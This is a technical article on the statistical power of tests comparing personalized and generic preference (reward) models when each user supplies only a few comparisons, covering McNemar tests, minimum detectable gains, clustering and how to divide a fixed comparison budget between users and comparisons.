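# Statistical power and significance testing for personalized preference models with few comparisons per user

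## What a per-user gain is and how few comparisons measure it

A personalized preference model predicts which of two AI responses a particular person will prefer. It is based on the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. To build a reward model, developers collect many people's choices between pairs of responses to the same prompt, then fit a model that can score any response. They tune the chatbot towards responses that score well, because people can't judge every response themselves. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score whoever is judging, so when two people prefer opposite responses, it can be right about only one of them. A personalized model also takes account of who is judging, so it should predict each person's choices better. This is hard to check because public datasets mostly hold between a handful and a few dozen usable comparisons per person.

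### Scoring two models on the same comparisons

A comparison, from here on, is one judgement by one user of which of two responses is better. Most reward models connect scores to comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write it this way for a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

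Here $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as the gap widens. Training fits $r$ to maximize the probability of the recorded choices.

In a personalized model, $r$ also depends on the user, in a way that varies by design. Cai and colleagues compute it as a weighted sum of a few scoring functions that all users share, with different weights for each user. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a short persona from the user's past choices and put it in the prompt of the model that judges new pairs. The design hardly matters for testing, because either way the model predicts a winner for each comparison. Its accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons (those not used in training or adaptation) where the user chose the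 predicted winner.

Now score a generic model, one that gives every user the same prediction, on the same held-out comparisons. Each comparison lands in one cell of a two-by-two table, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, use for any two models tested on the same items: both right, both wrong, only the personalized model right, only the generic model right. When one accuracy is subtracted from the other, the comparisons on which both models are right or both wrong cancel. Write $b$ for the share on which only the personalized model is right and $c$ for the share on which only the generic model is right. Then

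$$\delta_u = b - c, \qquad d = b + c$$

where $\delta_u$ is the per-user gain for user $u$ and $d$ is the disagreement rate, the share of comparisons on which the two models predict different winners. (With only two responses on offer, models that predict different winners can't both be wrong, which is why $b + c$ is exactly the disagreement rate.) So a gain can never exceed $d$. A personalized model that makes the same prediction as the generic one 95% of the time can be at most 5 percentage points better, however good its other properties.

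$\delta_u$ is the difference between the two models' true accuracies, meaning the accuracies they would have over an unlimited number of comparisons of the kind this user makes. We can only estimate it from the few comparisons we have.

The measured gain also depends on which generic model is the baseline. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on personalized chatbots, included an off-the-shelf model, a model tuned on everyone's pooled preferences and a model with parameters fitted to each user. Comparing the per-user model with the off-the-shelf one would credit personalization with everything the model learned about the whole population from tuning, so the pooled model is the fairer baseline. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) fits a shared part and a per-user part together, then scores the model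 on the same held-out pairs with the per-user part included and with it set to zero, so the two versions differ only in the per-user part.

### How much data one person supplies

Much of this work uses three datasets of human preferences. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors judge responses from two anonymous models. PRISM contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, with an emphasis on values and controversial subjects. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, which comes from 3,603 annotators in five countries. Ryan and colleagues filtered the Arena and PRISM data into a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, and Eldagla and colleagues prepared their own versions of PRISM and Community Alignment.

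| Data as prepared | Users | Median pairs per user | Held-out pairs for a typical user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena | 131 | 7 | about 2 |
| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM | 723 | 22 | about 7 |
| PRISM, Reward Basis Decomposition split | 1,029 | not stated | 15 (range 8 to 32) |
| Community Alignment, English, heavy users only | 200 | 225 | about 45 |

The Arena row has so little data partly because few visitors come back. Ryan and colleagues began with 33,000 comparisons from 13,383 users, but only 1,004 users had the five pairs the benchmark requires. They then kept only questions on which reasonable people might differ and dropped pairs on which five language-model judges all agreed, which left 131 users. The Community Alignment row, by contrast, overrepresents people with many comparisons, since Eldagla and colleagues included only people with at least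 50 usable pairs and then sampled 200 of them.

The numbers in the last column are much smaller than those in the one before it because adaptation and testing draw on the same supply of comparisons from each user. Cai and colleagues call the comparisons used for adaptation the support set and the rest, on which they evaluate the adapted model, the query set. Ryan and colleagues order each user's data by time and use the first half for adaptation, the next 20% for validation (choosing among candidate personas), and the last 30% for testing, which leaves two test pairs for someone with seven. *PerSPL* (2026), whose method also learns from unlabelled responses, uses more pairs for adaptation. It takes 25 labelled pairs from each Chatbot Arena user in the training population and 12 from each new user, so only users with more pairs than that have any left for testing.

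Testing on more of a user's comparisons leaves fewer for adapting the model, which can make it less accurate. In one of their Arena experiments, Ryan and colleagues found that each extra comparison available for adaptation raised accuracy by roughly 0.8 points, so moving five to the test set might lower accuracy by about 4 points. They did not see the same trend on PRISM, whose users had only five or six conversations each. With seven pairs per person, a researcher can adapt the model decently or test it somewhat informatively, but not both, and probably can't do either.

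The pair counts also somewhat overstate the amount of data, because pairs are not always separate judgements. Kirk and colleagues explain that a PRISM participant rated up to four responses to the opening prompt on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then two responses at each later turn. Four ratings make six pairs, but rating A above B and B above C already implies A above C. The median PRISM user in PersonalRewardBench has 22 pairs from 14 distinct queries in 5 conversations. In Community Alignment, people pick one response out of four. Zhang and colleagues count each pick once and report a median of 67 per annotator, against 19 in PRISM. If every pick yields three pairs, the heavy users' 225 pairs come from about 75 decisions. For the same reason, Eldagla and colleagues split their data by conversation turn, so that pairs from one judgement don't appear in both training and test sets.

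### A running example

Suppose 400 users each have 15 held-out comparisons, 6,000 in all, and the personalized and generic models predict different winners on 20% of them. The true gain averages 2 percentage points across users, with a standard deviation of 5 points. This standard deviation, which we call the spread, $\tau$, reflects real differences between people and contains no sampling noise. The 15 is PRISM's median in the table, and the other figures are assumptions chosen to be plausible. The example also treats the 15 comparisons as independent, which is optimistic given the last paragraph.

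For a typical user, the models differ on 3 of 15 comparisons. With 20% disagreement and an average gain of 2 points, only the personalized model is right on $b = 11\%$ of comparisons and only the generic model is right on $c = 9\%$, so the personalized model is right in just 55% of disagreements. About 14 of the 400 users will have no disagreements in their held-out data, and their measured gain will be zero whatever their true gain. If the true gains follow a bell curve, roughly a third of the users have a true gain below zero, meaning the personalized model predicts their choices worse than the generic one does.

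### P-values, power and intervals

Suppose the models differ on three comparisons for one user, and the personalized model is right on all three. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if neither model were better for this user. Each disagreement would then be a fair coin flip, and three flips land all heads or all tails one time in four, so $p = 0.25$. This is well above 0.05, the threshold below which researchers usually call a result significant.

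A false positive is a significant result when no gain exists. A 0.05 threshold keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for a single valid test. A test can also miss a gain that does exist. Its power is the probability of getting a significant result when there is a gain of a stated size. *NLPStatTest* (2020), which presents a toolkit for comparing language systems, notes that researchers in the field rarely calculate power in advance, although psychologists and clinical trialists routinely do.

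Card and colleagues illustrate power with two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 people gives a significant result more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 detects the same preference only about 30% of the time. By convention, a study with less than 80% power is underpowered. The minimum detectable gain is the smallest true gain that a design would detect with 80% power at the 5% level. Power grows with the number of comparisons and the size of the gain. For a gain of fixed size, it also grows as the two models agree more often, because fewer comparisons then add only noise.

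A confidence interval gives a range in place of a verdict. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. For an accuracy $\hat p$ measured on $n$ comparisons, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

A 95% confidence interval contains the true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with the observed score. If the personalized model gets 9 of one user's 15 comparisons right, it scores 60%, and the interval runs from about 36% to 80%. The model could therefore be worse than chance for this user or right four times in five. With 45 comparisons, as in Community Alignment, the same 60% score gives an interval of about 45% to 73%, which still includes 50%. With the two held-out pairs of a typical Arena user, a perfect score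 gives an interval of 34% to 100%.

The textbook interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would put that last user at exactly 100% with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations for reasons like this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested intervals on yes-or-no scores. With 15 data points, nominal 95% *t* intervals, which are closely related to the textbook interval, contained the true value 72% of the time, and Wilson intervals about 96%. On real evaluation data, the figures were 86% and 96%.

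The gain needs its own calculation, because both models face the same comparisons and many of their errors coincide. Each comparison adds +1, 0 or −1 to the tally, and the standard error of one user's measured gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \delta_u^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.02^2}{15}} \approx 11.5 \text{ points}$$

for a user with the average gain of 2. With 15 comparisons the measured gain can also only move in steps of 6.7 points, so no user can ever show a gain of 2. A user whose true gain is 2 points will show a positive measured gain about 45% of the time, zero 23% of the time, and a loss 32% of the time.

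### Three questions that need different data

Claims that "personalization helps users" tend to conflate three questions: whether a particular user gained, whether users gained on average, and whether users differ in how much they gain.

The estimate of a particular user's gain depends on that user's own comparisons. In the example there are 15, which leaves an error of 11.5 points, while the gain itself is probably within a few points of zero. Adding more users doesn't improve this estimate unless it also uses their results.

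The average gain $\delta$ is much easier to estimate, because all 6,000 comparisons contribute to one estimate and the errors that swamp any single user's result largely cancel across 400 users. A dataset can therefore be good for estimating an average but useless for individuals. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has between 767 and 1,074 test questions in each subject area, enough to estimate each reward model's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. But its statistics table counts questions and users as the same thing, so each user seems to supply only one test question, which is too few to estimate that user's gain.

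Even a reliable average does not show who benefits. A mean of 2 points could come from 400 people who each gain 2, or from 200 who gain 7 and 200 who lose 3. The second case has a spread of 5, as in the example. Anyone deciding whether to turn personalization on for everybody would want to know which case applies.

Finding out whether users differ requires separating real differences from noise, which is much larger. The 400 measured gains would have a standard deviation of about 11.5 points from noise alone, and about 12.5 if the true gains had a standard deviation of 5. That one-point increase is the evidence that users differ. Detecting it takes many users and at least two comparisons from each, because with only one comparison per user the measured gains have the same standard deviation whatever the true spread.

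## Power to detect a gain for a single user

The weakest useful claim about a single user is that the personalized model predicts that person's choices better than a coin flip. Fifteen comparisons are rarely enough to establish even this. A model that guessed would get 12 or more right 1.8% of the time, and 3 or fewer right equally often, so a score of 12 out of 15 has a p-value of 0.035. This test is two-sided, which means it counts lopsided results in either direction, and exact, which means it adds up the probabilities of the possible scores instead of approximating them with a bell curve. A score of 11 has a p-value of 0.12, so a significant result requires at least 12 correct predictions. A model whose true accuracy for this user is 60% reaches that threshold about 9% of the time, so the test's power is about 9%. The power is 30% at a true accuracy of 70%, and it reaches the conventional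 80% only at a true accuracy of about 84%.

Beating a coin flip is weak evidence that personalization helps, since a generic model can usually do it too. The personalized model needs to beat the generic one, which is harder to show.

### Why only disagreements count

The standard way to compare two models on the same items is McNemar's test (1947). It ignores comparisons on which both models predict the same winner, because these cancel out when we calculate the gain. The exact version applies the earlier coin-flip calculation, called the sign test, only to the disagreements. When all $k$ disagreements favour one model, the p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^k$.

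The table applies this to the running example, in which each user has 15 comparisons and the models disagree on 20% of them.

| Disagreements | P-value if all favour one model | Share of users with this many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 or higher | 40% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.063 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 4% |
| 7 or more | 0.016 or lower | 2% |

With fewer than six disagreements, the exact p-value can't fall below 0.05, whatever the user chooses. About 94% of users have fewer than six. For users with six, seven or eight, even one disagreement in the generic model's favour makes the result non-significant.

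If a user's true gain is 5 points, with only the personalized model right on 12.5% of comparisons and only the generic model right on 7.5%, the personalized model wins 62.5% of disagreements. It wins six out of six disagreements about 6% of the time, and the user has six or more disagreements only about 6% of the time. Summed over all significant outcomes, the power is about 0.3%, so a researcher would need to test roughly 300 such users to expect one correct detection.

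Power is low partly because the exact test is much stricter than its nominal 5% level. In the running example, a user with no gain gets a significant result only 0.16% of the time. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false positive rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios. With 10 to 30 pairs of observations, the exact test's rate averaged 0.9%. They advise against using it and recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios.

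With the mid-p test, five unanimous disagreements are enough for significance ($p = 0.031$), and power for the 5-point gain rises to 1.3%. The large-sample version of McNemar's test divides the difference between the two models' wins by the square root of the number of disagreements, and the result is significant if it exceeds 1.96. Four unanimous disagreements give exactly 2, which is enough. Power is then about 4%, with a false positive rate of about 3% in the example, so the test is valid overall. But among users with exactly four disagreements, one in eight would get a significant result even if no gain existed. Changing the test multiplies the power by 13 but still leaves it below 5%.

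### How many comparisons one user would need

The required number of comparisons follows from a short calculation. Keep a tally for one user, adding 1 when only the personalized model is right and subtracting 1 when only the generic model is right. After $n$ comparisons with no true gain, the tally has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{nd}$, so a result is significant above $1.96\sqrt{nd}$. With a true gain of $\delta_u$, the tally has mean $n\delta_u$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n(d-\delta_u^2)}$. For 80% power, 80% of the possible tallies must land above the threshold, which puts the mean 0.842 standard deviations above it:

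$$n\delta_u = 1.96\sqrt{nd} + 0.842\sqrt{n(d-\delta_u^2)}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ and solving gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.842\sqrt{d-\delta_u^2}\right)^2}{\delta_u^2}$$

*McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool for planning clinical trials, credits this formula to R. J. Connor (1987). The next table shows how many comparisons one user would have to supply.

| True gain | $d$ = 10% | $d$ = 20% | $d$ = 30% |
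| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | about 2,000 | about 3,900 | about 5,900 |
| 5 points | 312 | 626 | 940 |
| 10 points | 77 | 155 | 234 |

These are held-out comparisons, so the user would also have to supply more for adapting the model. A typical PRISM user has 15 comparisons, and even heavy Community Alignment users have only about 45.

Halving the gain quadruples the number of comparisons needed. For a fixed gain, that number is roughly proportional to the disagreement rate. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command for planning paired studies, shows the same effect with voters asked about two elections. With 100 voters and a shift of 10 points, power rises from 35% to 87% as the correlation between a voter's two answers rises from 0.2 to 0.8. For the same net gain, a personalized model that changes few of the generic model's predictions, mostly correctly, is therefore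 much easier to test than one that changes many.

The formula also gives the minimum detectable gain for a fixed $n$. When the gain is small relative to the disagreement rate $d$, this minimum is approximately $2.8\sqrt{d/n}$, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.842. For 15 comparisons and 20% disagreement, the approximation gives 32 points and the full formula gives 30. The gain can't exceed the disagreement rate, which is 20 points here, so no possible gain for this user is detectable with 80% power.

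The bell-curve approximation is rough at 15 comparisons, but an exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the personalized model is right on every disagreement, which is the full 20-point gain, the exact test has 6% power, because it needs at least six disagreements to reach significance and that many occur 6% of the time. The large-sample test needs at least four and has 35% power.

A user's gain can't exceed $d$, so setting the shortcut equal to $d$ gives the minimum data needed to detect any gain. The product $nd$ must be at least 7.85, which means about eight disagreements per user on average. At 20% disagreement, this takes about 40 comparisons. The heavy users of Community Alignment, with 45 comparisons, have just enough. Their minimum detectable gain is about 18 points, when the largest possible gain is 20, and their power to detect a 5-point gain is about 10% with the large-sample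 test. A typical Chatbot Arena user has two held-out pairs, too few for a significant result under any version of the test.

All of this assumes the comparisons are independent. When they aren't, for example because several pairs come from one set of ratings, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The researcher specifies how the data would arise if the gain had a given size, simulates thousands of datasets, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often it finds a significant gain in the right direction.

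### The same limits when people compare chatbots

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough*, studied the more familiar case in which people choose between the responses of two chatbots. Lee's rule of thumb for 90% power at the 5% level is

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ stands for the better chatbot's win rate minus one half, and not for a gain in accuracy. The rule carries over to personalization because two reward models that disagree are competing for the user's choice in the same way. The personalized model's win rate on disagreements is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta_u}{2d}$. For the user with a 5-point gain that is 62.5%, so Lee's $\delta$ is 0.125 and the rule gives 168 disagreements, or about 840 comparisons. This is more than the 626 in the table because Lee asks for 90% power.

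Lee then looked at how often real comparisons are this close. Among 34 pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each, six pairs (17.6%) had a win rate within 10 points of even. The median margin among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 votes to detect. Lee also claims in the abstract that most comparisons have small margins. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own figures, since the median margin over all 34 pairs was 32 points, which takes only 26 votes to detect. Lee attributes the large median to selection, because pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. Gains from personalization are probably among the harder ones to detect. The average user in the running example gains 2 points, which corresponds to a margin of 5 points on disagreements, smaller than the 7.2-point median among the Arena's close pairs.

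In one of Lee's worked examples, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, which implies that 731 votes are needed to detect a difference. Arena pairs typically have 500 or fewer, so Lee argues that a non-significant result there reflects the number of votes and is not evidence that the models are equally good.

In the running example, the exact test is non-significant 99.8% of the time for a user with no gain and 99.7% of the time for a user with a gain of 5 points. A non-significant result is therefore almost no evidence about whether a user has a 5-point gain or none.

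Lee's procedure for planning a study is less convincing. It takes the effect size from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, which is too few to measure an effect of this size. The 95% interval around 56% in 50 votes runs from about 42% to 69%. The upper end implies that 75 votes would be enough, but the interval also includes 50%, which would mean no gain, so no number of votes is certain to be enough. The requirement of 731 votes is therefore imprecise. It is safer to calculate the requirement for several plausible gains, as in the table above.

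### What a significant user would look like

Low power also distorts significant results. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two measures of this distortion. The type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. The type M (magnitude) error, or exaggeration ratio, is the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the true effect. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and there are almost no sign errors. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs below about 10%.

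Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents' children were 8 percentage points more likely to be girls than other parents' children. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well under 1 point. Gelman and Carlin calculated that even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from a study of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference eightfold on average.

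For a single user with 15 comparisons, the smallest gain that is significant under the exact test occurs when the models disagree six times and the same model wins all six. That is a measured gain of $6/15$, or 40 points. If the true gain is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it at least eightfold. If the models usually disagree on 20% of comparisons, the true gain can't exceed 20 points, but the measured gain can reach 40 because the models happened to disagree on 40% of this user's sample.

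Sign errors depend more on the assumed gain. For a user with a true gain of 5 points, about 4% of significant results would show a loss. For the average user, whose gain is 2 points, about 22% would. The large-sample test lowers the smallest significant gain to 27 points but raises the sign error rate for the 5-point user to about 10%. This is because four disagreements are more likely than six to all go the wrong way by chance.

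A power calculation that uses the measured gain can greatly overstate the study's power. For example, a user with six disagreements, all won by the personalized model, has a measured gain of 40 points and a measured disagreement rate of 40%. The power calculated from those figures is 74%, but if the true gain is 5 points, the power is only 0.3%. Gelman and Carlin therefore argue that the assumed effect must come from outside the study.

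Some statisticians doubt that these measures are worth reporting. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they help little in designing studies or interpreting results, and prefers the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would count as significant. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, explains that he doesn't typically use the calculations himself because he would rather not summarize data by significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised to learn this, given how forcefully the original paper recommended them. The critical effect size, which is the 40 points above, works well for single users. It depends only on the test and the number of comparisons, so we can spot a problem without guessing the true gain.

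Small paired samples give unstable results even without selection for significance. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From*, compared two ways of choosing video frames for a question-answering model. On 200 questions, the two versions disagreed 37 times and the new one did better on 22 of those, a gain of 3.5 points, which was below the minimum detectable gain of 8.5. On the full set of 900 questions, the gain was 1.2 points. When Lin drew random sets of 200 from the 900, 35.8% of them gave a result with the opposite sign to the full set's. The study is not about personalization, but its disagreement rate of 18.5% is close to the running example's, and its small sample had 13 times as many comparisons as one user has in that example.

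### Getting more out of each user

The easiest way to increase power is to use a one-sided test of whether the personalized model is better. The exact test can then reach significance with five disagreements, if all five favor the personalized model. Power for a 5-point gain rises from 0.3% to 1.3%, and the required number of comparisons falls from 626 to 493. However, the test can't detect that personalization made things worse, which makes it a poor choice when about a third of the users in the example have a true gain below zero. Researchers also have to choose the direction before they see the data.

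Graded data can help more. When users rate responses, as PRISM participants did, the gap between two ratings shows how strongly someone prefers one response. If half of the models' disagreements are near-ties on which the user picks almost at random, neither model can have an advantage on them. Leaving them out lowers the disagreement rate from 20% to 10% and keeps the whole 5-point gain, so the number of comparisons required falls from 626 to 312. This is a best case, since leaving out near-ties would hide any real advantage a model had on them. Lee drops ties for the same reason and also calls the result a best case.

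A reward model gives each response a probability of winning, and counting right and wrong predictions discards this information. Comparing log-likelihoods keeps it. For each comparison, take the logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the response the user chose, and subtract the generic model's value from the personalized model's. Suppose that on some kind of comparison a user picks the first response 70% of the time, and that the personalized model predicts 70% and the generic model 55%. Both models predict the same winner, so their accuracies will never differ, however much data is collected. The log-likelihood difference averages 0.047 per comparison with a standard deviation of 0.30, so about 310 comparisons would detect it with 80% power.

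Even so, 310 comparisons is twenty times what a typical PRISM user has. A model can also improve its log-likelihood without improving its accuracy, if its confidence becomes better calibrated but its predicted winners stay the same. Such a gain may be useful if developers train a chatbot on the scores, but it makes no difference if the model only picks the better of two responses. A single overconfident mistake can outweigh the gains from many other comparisons. If the generic model gives the user's chosen response a probability of 50%, a personalized model that gives it 2% loses 3.2 in log-likelihood, while one that gives it 70% gains only 0.34.

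Power improves most when researchers collecting new data show users only the pairs on which the two models disagree. They can identify these pairs in advance because both models can score a pair of responses before any user sees it. All 15 comparisons then carry information, and the test is the one that opened this section, which requires 12 wins out of 15. A model that wins 62.5% of disagreements reaches that threshold 13% of the time, up from 0.3% without this selection. For 80% power, the user has to judge 124 such pairs, about a fifth of the original 626. The number of comparisons needed falls roughly in proportion to the disagreement rate, so the reduction is greatest when the models rarely disagree. This method doesn't apply to existing datasets, where the test already uses every disagreement.

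This is consistent with Lee's results, because the predictions of two reward models already show which comparisons carry no information, while Lee's method has to use votes to learn where the information is. One of Lee's theoretical results is that when all types of prompt are about equally informative, no way of distributing votes does much better than spreading them in proportion. Lee also tested a two-stage method, which uses some votes to find the informative prompts and the rest on those prompts. In replays of real votes, it gave no benefit on Chatbot Arena and raised average power only from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts.

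Selecting only the comparisons on which the two models disagree changes what the study measures. A user with a 5-point gain over all comparisons has a 25-point gain over the selected ones, because the selection excludes the 80% on which the models agree. Multiplying the 25-point gain by the 20% disagreement rate gives the 5-point gain again. The researcher can estimate the disagreement rate without asking the user anything, by running both models on a random sample of the user's ordinary prompts and responses.

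The conversion works only if the selected pairs are a random draw from the disagreements in that ordinary material. If the researcher writes prompts designed to split the models, or keeps the pairs with the widest gap in scores, the result applies to those pairs and may be a poor guide to everyday use. Lee found a similar dependence on the choice of benchmark. For the same pairs of chatbots, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, and Lee warns that planning an open-ended study from MT-Bench margins will make differences look easier to detect than they are. The selected comparisons also depend on which two models produced them. If a study later switches to a stronger generic baseline, the set of disagreements will change, and users will have judged only some of the new set.

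## Power to detect an average gain, and the choice between more users and more comparisons

The 6,000 comparisons in the running example can't show which of the 400 users gained, but they can usually show that users gained on average. One user's measured gain differs from the population average for two reasons. That person's true gain differs from the average, with variance $\tau^2$ across users, and a limited number of comparisons measures it with noise. If $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of a single comparison, $n$ comparisons leave a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The two variances add, and averaging over $U$ users divides the total by $U$:

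$$\text{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}{U}, \qquad \sigma^2 \approx d - \delta^2$$

In the example, $\tau^2$ is 0.0025 and $\sigma^2/n$ is $0.1996/15 = 0.0133$, so the standard error of the average gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0025 + 0.0133}{400}} \approx 0.63 \text{ points}$$

The minimum detectable gain is 2.8 standard errors, or about 1.8 points. The true gain of 2 points is just above that, and the power to detect it is about 89%.

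The next table applies the same assumptions (20% disagreement, a spread of 5 points and independent comparisons) to the datasets described earlier, using the typical number of held-out pairs for every user.

| Data | Users × held-out pairs | Standard error | Minimum detectable average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena | 131 × 2 | 2.8 points | 7.8 points |
| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM | 723 × 7 | 0.65 points | 1.8 points |
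| PRISM, Reward Basis Decomposition split | 1,029 × 15 | 0.39 points | 1.1 points |
| Community Alignment, heavy users | 200 × 45 | 0.59 points | 1.6 points |

All but the Arena data could detect an average gain of 2 points.

The $\tau^2$ term is there because the 400 users are a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a larger unseen population, and the same reasoning applies to users. A different 400 users would give a somewhat different average gain even if we could measure every gain perfectly. If a claim covers only the 400 users in the study, the term drops out and the standard error is about 0.58 points, but claims about personalization are nearly always meant to cover future users too.

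### What happens when an analysis ignores users

It is tempting to pool all 6,000 comparisons and treat them as independent. This gives a standard error of 0.58 points instead of 0.63, because it overlooks the fact that comparisons from one user share that user's true gain. The design effect is the factor by which this sharing multiplies the variance of the average:

$$1 + (n-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

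Here $\rho$ is the share of the variance in single comparisons that comes from differences between users. It is 0.012 in the example, so the design effect at 15 comparisons per user is about 1.17. A pooled test at the 5% level would then have a false positive rate of about 7%, which is a small problem.

A pooled test, which ignores which user each comparison came from, has a higher false positive rate when users supply more comparisons. With 45 comparisons per user, the design effect is 1.5 and the false positive rate is 11%. If a study tested on all 225 pairs from each heavy Community Alignment user, the design effect would be 3.8 and the false positive rate would be 31%.

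Evan Miller measured the same problem in ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that treats questions as independent. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same school mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test. These ratios are for one model's score, which depends heavily on how easy each passage is. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes much of that dependence, so I expect weaker clustering in gains, though only data from the two models being compared can confirm it.

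### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose researchers can afford 6,000 held-out comparisons and may divide them among users however they like.

| Users × comparisons | Standard error of the average | Power for a 2-point average gain | Power to detect that users differ | Standard error for one user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,000 × 1 | 0.58 points | 93% | impossible | 45 points |
| 400 × 15 | 0.63 points | 89% | 77% | 11.5 points |
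| 40 × 150 | 0.98 points | 53% | over 99% | 3.6 points |

The column on whether users differ uses a one-sided F test, which checks whether the variation between users is larger than the variation within users would produce. Having many users is best for detecting an average gain, while having many comparisons per user helps detect differences between users and gains for individual users. The middle design has only slightly less power to detect an average gain and makes it possible to test whether users differ, so it is a good default for studying both.

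With 40 users, even unlimited comparisons from each would leave the standard error of the average gain at $5/\sqrt{40} = 0.79$ points, so power to detect a 2-point gain never exceeds 72%.

Psychologists face the same choice between participants and trials. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, use the formula above with participants in place of users and trials in place of comparisons. They reanalyzed data from eight kinds of experiment, and in all of them the variation within participants was larger than the variation between them, so extra trials raised power. One dataset came from a gambling task in which 504 people each made 100 choices between good and bad decks of cards. Increasing the trials per person from 5 to 40 cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200, but increasing them from 40 to 100 reduced it little further. In that task the noise in a single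 choice was about three times the spread between people. In the running example it is nine times the spread, so a user must supply 80 comparisons before $\sigma^2/n$ falls to $\tau^2$, and extra comparisons stay useful for longer.

*How Many Participants?* (Jeff Miller, 2023) summarizes a mathematical result by Rouder and Haaf that for any fixed total number of trials, more participants always give more power. The advantage is small when noise is much larger than the spread, as the first two rows of the table show. The result assumes that the effect doesn't change as people do more trials. To test what happens in real data, Miller drew virtual experiments from eight large reaction-time datasets with 19 known effects. Many participants with few trials each did better for 14 effects, few participants with many trials did better for one, and the two approaches tied for four. Some of the differences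 were much larger than the theory allows. For one effect, which was largest at the start of a session and shrank with practice, 20 people with 10 trials per condition gave 57.8% power and 10 people with 20 trials gave 11.5%, at a very strict significance threshold. Another effect was close to zero in the first two trials and took 10 to 20 trials to reach full size, so giving each person too few trials reduced power.

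A gain from personalization probably resembles the slow-starting effect, since the model has to learn about a user before it can help. This changes the budget calculation, because the 6,000 × 1 design assumes that the comparisons used for adaptation are free. Suppose instead that each user must first supply $m$ comparisons for adaptation, and that these count towards the total. Minimizing the variance of the average for a fixed total then gives

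$$n = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{m}$$

With $m = 15$ adaptation comparisons per user, the best number of held-out comparisons is about 35 per user. A total of 12,000 comparisons then covers 240 users and gives 93% power to detect a 2-point gain. Testing each user on a single held-out comparison would allow 750 users but give only 23% power, because 15 of every 16 comparisons would go to adaptation. The case for recruiting as many users as possible is therefore much weaker in personalization than in psychology, and it holds fully only when the adaptation data already exist.

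### Pairs from one rating task, and users who share prompts

The calculations so far treat a user's comparisons as independent given that user's true gain, but the six pairs from one set of four ratings are not independent. Suppose the personalized model ranks four responses in exactly the reverse order of the generic model, so that they disagree on all six pairs. If the user's own ranking is random, treating the pairs as six independent coin flips gives a 3.1% chance that all six favour the same model, which is the exact test's p-value. But there are only 24 ways to order four responses, and in two of them all six pairs favour the same model, so the real probability is $2/24$, or 8.3%. The single-user result that just reached significance in the last section is therefore not significant if all six disagreements came from one set of ratings.

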